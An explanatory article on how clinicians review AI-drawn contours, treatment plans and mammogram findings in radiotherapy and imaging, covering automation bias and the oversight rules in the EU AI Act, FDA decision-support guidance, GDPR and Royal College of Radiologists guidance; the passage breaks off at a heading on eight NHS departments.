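# Human oversight of AI in radiotherapy and medical imaging: review, explanation and accountability

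## How AI suggestions enter radiotherapy and image reading

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy and medical imaging means that a named person can understand, question, change or reject the software's output before or while it affects a patient. Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, and more than half of cancer patients receive it, according to Chow (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*. Medical imaging uses X-rays and other scans to look for disease and follow its course. In both fields, software trained on large collections of past cases now outlines organs, drafts treatment plans, recommends doses and marks suspicious findings. A clinician or medical physicist then reviews the result, as laws and professional rules often require. Medical physicists are responsible for the accuracy and safety of radiation equipment,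 dose calculations and plans. What the reviewer has to look at and the time available vary considerably from one step of care to the next.

### From planning scan to treatment plan

Patients have already been diagnosed when they reach the radiotherapy department. Their first appointment is for a planning scan, normally computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays. The patient lies in the position they will hold during treatment. The scan shows the anatomy and gives the electron density of the tissue at each point, which the planning software needs to calculate how the beam will deposit its dose. In the English cancer centres studied in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026), staff take about two weeks to turn this scan into a finished plan.

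The next step is contouring. A contour is the outline of an organ or tumour on one slice of a scan, which can have up to a hundred slices. Staff outline the organs at risk, meaning healthy tissue near the tumour that the radiation should spare, such as the bladder and rectum in prostate cancer. They also outline the target volume, the region meant to receive the prescribed dose, with margins for unseen disease and for movement. According to Baeza and colleagues, specialised radiographers, dosimetrists (who specialise in planning) and clinical scientists all draw organs at risk in England, but the oncologist evaluates and approves every contour.

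AI has advanced furthest in contouring. Older software copied contours from a previous patient by stretching that patient's scan to fit the new one. Current tools use deep neural networks, which learn from scans that experts have already contoured and then assign each point in a new scan to a structure. The result is a first draft for a person to accept, edit or reject. According to Chow, the networks do well on organs such as the bladder and lungs and less well on target volumes in crowded regions such as the head and neck, where the right boundary depends partly on a clinical judgement about how far the tumour may have spread.

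The radiation oncologist also prescribes a total dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation, and the number of daily sessions over which to give it, for example 60 Gy in 20 sessions. AI models can use scans, dose and clinical data to estimate a patient's chance of tumour control or of side effects, and the oncologist can weigh that estimate when choosing the dose. These models are much less mature than contouring software. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) found that many published models rely only on past records and lack robust testing on patients from elsewhere.

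A dosimetrist or physicist then makes the treatment plan, which consists of a computed set of beams and the dose distribution they produce in the patient. The planner enters the dose the target should get and the limits for each organ at risk, and an optimisation program adjusts the beams until the calculated dose is as close to these goals as possible. The goals conflict. For example, a rectum that lies against the prostate will always receive some of the dose. The planner therefore usually changes the priorities and runs the program several times.

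AI enters treatment planning mostly as a source of benchmarks. Knowledge-based planning software compares the patient's anatomy with that of earlier patients and predicts how low the dose to each organ could go, and the planner uses the prediction as a goal. Newer networks predict the whole dose distribution at once. Chow describes a fully automatic chain that needs only a prescription and a CT scan. Two separately trained networks contour the same patient, another program checks the contours by comparing the two sets, and a script then sets the beams and makes the plan. All these tools reproduce the planning practices of the hospitals whose plans they learned from, and those practices may not be the best.

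### Approval, delivery and adaptation on the table

An oncologist and a medical physicist both approve the plan. The oncologist judges whether it is the right treatment for the patient, looking at the dose on each slice of the scan and at the dose-volume histogram, a graph that shows how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. The physicist checks that the calculation is right and that the machine can deliver the plan, often by recalculating the dose with a second program or by firing the beams at a detector with no patient present.

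On each treatment day, radiation therapists (therapeutic radiographers in Britain) position the patient, take a quick scan on the treatment machine, compare it with the planning scan and shift the table to match. In spring 2026, ASTROnews, the magazine of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, described a start-up's AI tool that scores each of these scans for the probability of a clinically significant error, so that oncologists can look at the highest-scoring ones first.

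Moving the table corrects a shift in the patient's position, but not changes such as a filled bladder or a shrunken tumour. Online adaptive radiotherapy deals with these changes by redoing the contours and the plan while the patient lies on the table. Staff take a new scan, software proposes contours for that day's anatomy, and a clinician corrects them. The software then optimises a new plan, and the clinician chooses between it and the original plan after comparing how each would treat the day's anatomy. The physicist has to check the plan by calculation, because nobody can measure a test beam while the patient is on the table. Work that otherwise takes up to two weeks has to be done in minutes. Slow, careful review has a drawback here, because organs keep moving while the clinician edits.

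### One mammogram, one reader or two

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (2026). The reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting images), has to find those few without calling back too many of the rest.

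In the United States, one radiologist commonly reads each mammogram, often with detection software. The radiologist reports the result using the categories of the American College of Radiology (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists a likelihood of cancer and a next step for each category.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
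|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis, usually a needle biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
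| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

The boundary between BI-RADS categories 3 and 4 matters most when reading with AI, because a suggestion that moves a radiologist's estimate of the chance of malignancy from just under 2% to just over it changes the recommendation from a six-month follow-up to a biopsy. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, stress that a reader should not use category 0 for a finding that already looks suspicious, so it is not a way to avoid that decision.

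In England, the national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), requires every mammogram to be examined by two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers. This is called double reading. The readers decide whether the woman returns to routine screening or is recalled for assessment. When they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small panel. To lower a high recall rate, some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to recall the woman. Arbitration cannot catch a cancer that both readers miss, because the case is not referred.

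The English software lets a service hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader, so that the second reading is an independent check. Hiding the opinion is optional, though, and paperwork sometimes reveals it.

AI can be used in several ways in this pathway. It can mark spots on the image for the reader to look at again. It can also score whole examinations so that low-scoring ones go to one reader and high-scoring ones to two, an approach tested in the Swedish MASAI trial. Or it can replace one of the two readers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. In November 2026 England began recruiting for EDITH, a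 trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women, to test whether one specialist using AI is enough to read most mammograms.

### Measuring contours and readings

Studies of AI contours mostly report two kinds of metric. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, for example, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used both to score a network they had trained on 166 patients.

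Dice overlap compares the areas (or, in three dimensions, the volumes) inside two contours. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 when the AI's and physician's contours coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. If the AI contour covers 100 pixels, the physician's covers 120 and they share 99, the score is (2 × 99)/(100 + 120), or 0.90.

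Surface distance is how far apart the two outlines are, in millimetres. For each point on one outline, the software finds the nearest point on the other. Suppose that of 100 points on the first outline, 90 are 1 mm from the second, 6 are 4 mm away and 4 are 12 mm away. The mean surface distance is 1.6 mm. The largest distance, called the Hausdorff distance, is 12 mm. Many studies report the 95th percentile instead, here 4 mm, so that a few stray points have less effect on the result. A full calculation repeats the measurement from the second outline to the first.

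Neither number shows where the error lies. If an AI contour leaves out 40 pixels from an organ of 1,000 and is otherwise perfect, Dice is still 0.98, even if the missing strip is next to the tumour, where the dose is highest. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* also criticises Dice because it can miss errors that matter clinically.

Image reading is usually measured by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the reader identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 80 have cancer. A reader who recalls 64 of the 80 has a sensitivity of 80%. If the same reader also recalls 496 of the 9,920 women without cancer, specificity is 95%, but only 64 of the 560 recalled women, about one in nine, have cancer. When a disease is this rare, a small drop in specificity causes many needless recalls.

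### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might recall a woman for more tests because the software marked a spot, even though the image plainly shows a harmless calcification. A radiologist might also overlook a visible mass because the software didn't mark it.

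Anchoring is the tendency for a starting value to bias a later judgement, even when the person knows that the value needs correcting. Suppose an AI contour of the rectum extends 6 mm too far forward, and a physician notices and moves it back by 4 mm. The physician would have drawn the edge correctly on a blank slice, but starting from the draft has left a 2 mm error. Anyone judging oversight from a log of edits would count this as a success, because the physician reviewed and edited the contour.

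People can anchor on a colleague's opinion as well as on AI output. A second mammogram reader who knows the first reader's opinion may be swayed by it, which is one argument for hiding that opinion. With AI, anchoring depends on the order of work, because a person who examines the images before seeing the output has their own judgement to compare it with.

### What a reviewer can check on the spot

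A reviewer can check a contour directly by laying it over the scan and seeing whether it follows the edge of the organ, such as the bladder. Contouring software sometimes outlines a structure in the wrong part of the body, and an attentive reviewer can spot this error without knowing anything about neural networks.

If software recommends 66 Gy for a lung tumour where the oncologist would have given 60, nothing on the screen shows which dose is better. Tumour control and lung damage appear months or years later, and even then one patient's outcome does not show which dose was better, because nobody learns what the other dose would have done. The oncologist can only compare the recommendation with guidelines, experience and any reasons the software offers.

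Reviewers can only partly check much of what AI produces. They can confirm that a treatment plan keeps every organ within its dose limit, but cannot easily tell whether a better plan was possible. The margin of a target volume covers disease that no scan shows, so reviewers cannot check it against the images alone. When software marks a mammogram, the reader can see the marked feature, but it takes a biopsy to establish whether it is cancer. A cancer that both the software and the reader missed may be found only when the woman develops symptoms.

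According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, most radiotherapy products cleared by regulators do bounded tasks, where performance can be tested objectively and oversight is straightforward. By ASTROnews's count, about 70 of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the American market are for radiation oncology, and most of those draw contours.

The best figures on use come from Britain, where the heads of every cancer centre and radiology department answer an annual census. *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) reported that 81% of cancer centres used AI to plan radiotherapy in 2025, mainly for contouring. Among radiology departments, 75% used AI of some kind, and 58% used it to help identify features on scans.

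The other figures come from volunteers, who are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. *Contouring in transition* found that about two thirds of 163 respondents in German-speaking countries used AI contouring routinely. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* (2026) reported that 47% of 215 breast radiologists in the United States had detection software. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 American radiotherapy professionals, 68 of whom used AI. Of those 68, 88% used it for contouring, 24% for treatment planning and 9% for support with prescribing. Only three described AI as driving clinical decisions, though another eight were unsure what part it played in theirs.

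## What human oversight means and what the rules require

Human oversight, as defined earlier, requires a named person who can step in before or while an AI output affects a patient. A department does not qualify if everyone shares the responsibility and nobody in particular checks the output. The named person must be able to intervene on the day, so permission in a protocol is not enough. An audit that finds a wrong contour after the last session does not qualify either, because it comes too late for that patient, though it may help later ones.

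### Four arrangements

The definition allows wide variation in how much the person does. The possible arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | Care waits | An oncologist accepts, edits or rejects each AI contour |
| A person can veto | The output takes effect | Software returns low-scoring women to routine screening unless a reader objects within a day |
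| A person monitors a stream of cases | All the outputs take effect | A physicist reads monthly figures on automatic plan checks and can switch the software off |
| No person is involved | The output takes effect | Software clears a mammogram that nobody looks at |

The first example describes ordinary practice, and the other three are hypothetical. In radiotherapy, a person formally decides each case. But if a clinician habitually accepts every contour unless something looks odd, the software's answer becomes the default and the clinician is only exercising a veto, even though the rules have not changed.

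Monitoring cases meets the definition of oversight only if the person can also intervene in a live case. Reviewing monthly figures can protect future patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose plan has already gone wrong. A single pathway can also combine arrangements. In the MASAI trial, for example, software set the number of readers, and the readers decided whom to recall.

### Review, independent check and approval

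A record that someone "checked" an AI output can mean several things. In a review, someone looks at the output and accepts, edits or rejects it. Because the reviewer starts from the software's answer, that answer may anchor their judgement. In an independent check, someone forms a judgement before seeing the output, then compares the two.

Approval is a formal act, normally an electronic signature, that allows care to go on to the next step. The signature shows who took responsibility and when, but not how closely they looked. An oncologist who opens three slices out of 100 leaves the same signature as one who scrolls through all of them.

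A check can be independent of one part of the process and still depend on another. When a physicist recalculates the dose with a second program, the result doesn't depend on the first program's arithmetic, but both programs use the same scan and contours. If the AI contour left out part of the rectum, both will calculate matching doses for the wrong shape. Similarly, two contouring networks trained on the same hospital's cases may produce matching contours because they learned the same pattern from those cases.

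### Five conditions, tested on one adapted plan

The power to reject an output is of little use unless the reviewer has authority, information, time, competence and a workable alternative. Online adaptive radiotherapy makes all of these harder to provide. In an invented case, a man with prostate cancer is lying on the treatment table for session 11 of 20, and his bladder is fuller than on the planning scan. The software has drawn the day's contours and optimised a new plan, but its rectum contour stops 5 mm short of the front wall, which lies against the prostate. The physician has six minutes to review the contours.

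The physician must have the authority to reject the plan without asking anyone. A doctor covering for a colleague has the right to sign, but may hesitate to change the colleague's target volume. Refusing becomes even harder if the department measures performance by the number of completed adaptive sessions.

*Information.* The dose-volume histogram looks reassuring in this case because the planning program counts only the tissue inside the contour as rectum. The strip of rectum left outside the contour is close to the prostate and receives a high dose, but it is missing from the rectum's curve. The physician can find the error only by looking at the contour on the scan, because more graphs of the same kind would omit the same strip.

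If the scan has 80 slices, a six-minute review allows 4.5 seconds per slice. A sensible physician will concentrate on the slices around the prostate and skim the rest, which works as long as the errors are where the physician expects them. Taking longer is not a simple fix, because the patient's bladder keeps filling.

*Competence.* A reviewer needs to know what a rectum looks like on a scan, but that may not be enough. It also helps to know how the particular network fails, for example whether it tends to draw the rectum too short when there is gas inside. A physician who has reviewed hundreds of the network's contours may have learned this already, but someone new to it has to learn it in training.

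The physician needs a workable alternative to approving the plan. They can correct the contour and optimise again, but this takes more time. They can use the original plan, but the fuller bladder may have made that worse too. The last resort is to take the patient off the table and try again later, which may rarely be practical on a day with a full list. A physician with no good alternative will probably approve a plan they would otherwise have sent back.

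Legislators have written some of these conditions into law almost word for word. They have left others, time above all, to the hospital.

### What the AI Act requires of manufacturers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is in this class if a notified body (an organisation that assesses products before they go on sale) has to assess it. That covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

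MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers, gives the details by type of device. The EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group, both made up of member state representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. MDCG (2025) counts all devices in the middle and upper risk classes (IIa, IIb and III) as high-risk, except those a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house rules of device law. A contouring network that a university hospital trains for its own patients may therefore be exempt from the oversight rules that apply to a commercial product doing the same job.

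The central provision is Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. It first requires the provider, in practice the manufacturer, to build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes approving contours without looking at them.

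Article 14 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The manufacturer can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The article therefore doesn't require a person to decide each case. If the risk is low enough, a veto or monitoring might satisfy it.

The manufacturer must also supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

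- **Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs.** The physician in the prostate case would need to know how well the network contours the rectum and in which patients it does badly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** Article 14 mentions this tendency by name, especially for systems that give people recommendations.
- **Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.** A mammogram reader needs to know, for example, whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of cancer or only a high rank among other mammograms.
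- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This is the condition of authority. Article 14 does not add that a good alternative must be at hand.
- **Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** This matters more for a machine that is delivering a beam than for contouring software, whose output has no effect until someone accepts it.

The list of oversight requirements covers information well and authority fairly well, but it doesn't say how much time the overseer should get or how many errors they should catch. The duty about automation bias is weak because a person can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes the division of responsibility for this bias between manufacturers and deployers as asymmetric. A manufacturer can easily write a warning about over-reliance, but the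 hospital controls the things that probably matter more, such as the length of the worklist and the number of staff.

The closest thing to a second-opinion requirement in Article 14 is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. No such rule applies to tumour contours or mammograms.

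MDCG treats human oversight as one of several ways to control risk, which it ranks by priority. Manufacturers should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then provide safety information. For the shortened rectum contour, the manufacturer would first improve the network, then add an alert for a rectum that differs sharply from the one on the planning scan, and only then put a warning in the manual. Relying on the physician to notice the error is a poor substitute for the earlier steps.

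The same guidance recognises that an override can be dangerous. Its example is a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose software should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would leave the patient at risk. On explanation, Article 14 refers only to the interpretation tools available, but MDCG reads the Act and device law together as requiring manufacturers to make the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour" understandable. It is doubtful whether any current method can reveal a network's logic.

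### What the AI Act requires of hospitals

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, which here usually means the hospital. MDCG warns that a deployer differs from a "user" in device law, who is the professional operating the device. A manufacturer could therefore give the hospital all the information it needs without any of it reaching the physician who operates the device.

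The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties in full. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Two of the five conditions appear here by name. One can read "support" as including enough time and a workable fallback, but the article does not specify either, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A hospital that gives its physicians six minutes, or even three, for an adapted plan does not obviously break the rule.

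Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health or safety, they must tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. After a serious incident, they must inform the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This is oversight of the product as a whole, and it depends on clinic staff reporting the contours they correct. If physicians correct rectum contours without reporting them, nobody learns that the network repeatedly draws them too short.

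The hospital has to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Some radiation damage appears only years after treatment, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have no log of what the software did for a patient whose injury appeared later. It would also have trouble arguing that six months was a suitable period for radiotherapy.

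Article 26 also includes a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and access to essential services. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different list, Annex I, so this article does not normally entitle patients to be told that a network has contoured their organs.

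### The Digital Omnibus and the move to 2028

None of these duties bind the makers or users of medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reported. The high-risk rules will apply to Annex I products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Hospitals' duties start on the same day, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

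The legislators chose the later dates because the technical standards and guidance that manufacturers need were not ready. Device makers had wanted more than a delay, arguing that device law already overlaps with much of the AI Act and that complying with both is wasteful. The European Parliament at one stage proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where hardly any of the high-risk rules apply directly. According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise kept devices in Section A. As a smaller concession to the industry, the European Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

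Software already on sale may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that systems that reach the market before the start date come under the high-risk rules only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A contouring program on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for some time, but manufacturers retrain their networks, and retraining may well count as a significant change.

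The position of medical devices could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move them to Section B after all. The proposed wording, which appears in amendments from the European doctors' organisation CPME (2026), would let the Commission write AI requirements into device rules, "taking into account" the part of the Act that contains Article 14. It does not mention the part that contains Article 26. If the proposal passes as it stands, manufacturers would probably still have some version of the oversight duty, but the hospital's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers could no longer apply in this area unless other law replaced it.

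### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

American law uses human review for a different purpose. A provision of the 21st Century Cures Act takes some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the hands of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explained how it reads the provision in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

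1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result, a radiology report or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
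4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Almost all the software in radiotherapy and image reading fails the first criterion. FDA counts finding normal or abnormal structures, measuring them, and working out the size and shape of a suspected nodule as analysing an image. One of its examples is software that makes a radiotherapy plan from CT or magnetic resonance images "for review by" a professional. This software remains a device despite the review. It also fails the third criterion, because FDA regards a finished treatment plan as a specific directive.

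Whether software is regulated can therefore depend on the form of its input. A radiologist's statement that a BI-RADS category 4 lesion is present counts as medical information, so software that uses the statement may be exempt, but software that finds the same lesion on the mammogram cannot be. This makes some sense, because in the first case a human has already interpreted the image and signed the finding.

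According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, draft EU guidelines on Annex III systems state that adding a clinician's review does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The manufacturer must provide for human oversight once a system is in that class. US law is less strict, because a real opportunity for review can exempt software from device regulation entirely, provided that the software does not process images or signals.

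#### What "independently review the basis" means

The phrase describes a kind of review rather than an independent check, because the clinician sees the recommendation before examining the basis for it. To make this possible, FDA recommends that manufacturers state the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result.

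In an FDA example close to breast screening, a program uses the findings of a patient's mammogram report and other data from her record to list follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still counts the program as a device because the makers have not adequately disclosed which inputs it uses, given details on whether the development and validation data were independent of each other, or shown which variables most influenced the list. The doctor therefore cannot judge whether the list is right for a particular patient.

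The test is limited to what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible, and manufacturers can meet much of it through labelling that clinicians may never read. FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians reject bad advice in practice.

#### Single recommendations

Software that gives one specific answer normally fails the third criterion, because FDA sees it as directing the professional's judgement. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with a diagnostic recommendation,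 for a professional to revise and finalise. The exception no longer applies if either program also analyses an image or laboratory signal itself.

This exception covers little radiotherapy software. Software that recommends 66 Gy for a lung tumour usually uses the scan, which disqualifies it. Even a program that used only age, tumour stage and lung function would have trouble qualifying, because the exception requires that only one option be appropriate, and 60 Gy may be as defensible as 66 Gy.

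#### Decisions against the clock

FDA considers time, which Article 14 does not mention. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. The agency reasons that automation bias grows under time pressure. It distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). The guidance cites one source here, a 2004 conference paper on decision support by M. L. Cummings, and that is weak support for such a broad rule.

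The 2022 version of the guidance already counted urgency against software under the third criterion, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) set out. The 2026 version moved urgency to the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has stayed the same and that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The examples give some idea of what it means. Software that predicts heart trouble in general can pass, but software that predicts it for the next 24 hours cannot.

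An adapted plan that a physician must approve within minutes is clearly time-critical by that standard. But this would not change the planning software's regulatory status, because the software analyses a scan and is therefore already a device. FDA considers whether hurried people can properly review a recommendation only when deciding which software to regulate. The guidance does not cover what the agency then requires of a device, so it does not give the physician more time to review the plan.

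The safeguard here is that the conditions of use for adaptive systems require both a physician and a medical physicist to approve the plan. The two approvals catch different errors. The physicist's recalculation starts from the approved contours, so the shortened rectum contour would pass unless the physicist also happened to look at the anatomy. A plan with both approvals may therefore have contours that only the physician has checked. Professional bodies such as the Royal College of Radiologists give more detailed advice on reviewing contours.

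### What explanation a patient can claim

A patient who learns that software contoured their organs or suggested their dose may want to know what part it played. The AI Act contains a right to an explanation, but it mostly doesn't cover medical devices. Under Article 86 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*), people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A decision that led to a harmful dose of radiation would seem to meet both conditions, but the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and contouring, planning and mammography software is normally high-risk through Annex I.

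There may be exceptions. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that emergency patient triage systems may qualify as high-risk under Annex III, according to draft EU guidelines. Osborne Clarke adds that tools sorting patients by stage of disease, including cancer, need careful analysis if they use biometric data. Some software could then fall under both Annex I and Annex III. MDCG advises that Annex I alone should prevail in such cases, but this advice concerns the assessment before sale and does not settle whether a patient keeps the right to an explanation.

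The other route is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. The word "solely" limits these rights in medicine, because a clinician signs off nearly everything.

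The EU's Court of Justice somewhat reduced that obstacle in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case. A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The agency argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

By analogy, a patient could argue that a dose recommendation was the real decision if the oncologist in practice always followed it. The case was about credit, however, and a hospital would answer that its physicians examine each patient and are free to disagree. The patient's claim to an explanation under Article 22 would fail if the physician truly weighed the recommendation, but would be stronger if the physician signed without looking. An approval signature alone could not settle this, since it doesn't record how much review took place.

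In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, another credit case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. For a dose recommendation, this might mean telling the patient that better lung function would have raised the suggested dose from 60 to 66 Gy. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

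Most radiotherapy patients will learn more from their own records. In *FT v DW*, a dispute between a dentist and a patient, the court ruled in October 2023 that patients can have a first copy of their medical records free of charge and without giving a reason. For radiotherapy, that copy should include the treatment plan and the approved contours. The software's first draft of the contours might be missing if the hospital kept only the corrected version, and without that draft no one can tell what the reviewer changed.

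## Reviewing and correcting AI-drawn contours

Contours should be among the easiest AI outputs to check. The most detailed British advice on checking them is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024). *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026) restates its central rule that whoever approves an AI contour has overall responsibility for its use. The approver is usually an oncologist, but a department's radiation safety protocols can give the job to a radiographer or dosimetrist.

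### What the guidance asks of a department

Before using a product on patients, a department has to commission it by testing it on local scans, because software that worked well elsewhere may do worse with a different scanner or different contouring conventions. The College asks for at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol, including difficult ones such as patients who are very large, have had surgery or have metal implants. Staff compare the AI contours geometrically with carefully checked human ones, make treatment plans from both to see how the dose changes, and inspect the contours by eye. There is no agreed pass mark for the geometric scores.

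Testing software on 20 cases will show whether it draws the rectum badly in most patients, but may well miss an occasional failure. If a network goes badly wrong in one patient in 50, a sample of 20 has a two-in-three chance of including no such patient. The College acknowledges this limitation and relies on the clinician who looks at each patient's contours to catch rare failures. Geometric scores are a poor substitute for this visual check. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software* describes a case in which the contour of a partly collapsed lung scored well but was rated a failure on visual assessment.

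Commissioning should also produce a written scope of use listing the organs, scan types and patient groups the department has tested, along with exclusions such as patients with artificial hips. Reviewers should get a list of the errors found in testing.

For daily review, the College wants clinicians to check every structure on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the target volume and the organs next to it. It warns that AI contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to see. Typical errors are an oesophagus that stops too early, a missing slice, or a bowel contour that leaves out the wall next to a gas bubble. Reviewing contours is therefore a different skill from drawing them and needs its own training.

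Clinicians may not be following this advice. Those interviewed by Baeza and colleagues said they reviewed contours exactly the same way whether a colleague or the software had drawn them. One radiographer said that when patients lay face down, the software swapped left and right and drew the head of the thigh bone outside the body. A reviewer could easily catch errors like these, but might well accept a smooth oesophagus contour that ends two slices early.

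The College advises clinicians to edit a contour only where the change will affect the treatment plan. A 4 mm error on a thigh bone far from the high-dose region can stay, but the same error on the rectal wall beside the prostate probably needs correcting. This saves time, but contours are ordinarily drawn before the plan is made, so the reviewer has to predict where the dose will fall.

Once the software is in use, the department should run it on a stored library of test scans at least once a year and after any change in imaging, such as an upgrade to the scanner's software, which can change how the network performs. The College also recommends archiving the original contour files, which would preserve the AI's first draft that a patient's record might otherwise lack.

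Reviewers should keep up their manual contouring, if necessary by drawing some cases from scratch. Job plans should include dedicated time for review. This is a useful addition to the AI Act, which leaves review time to the hospital, although the College doesn't say how many minutes are enough.

### Eight NHS departments

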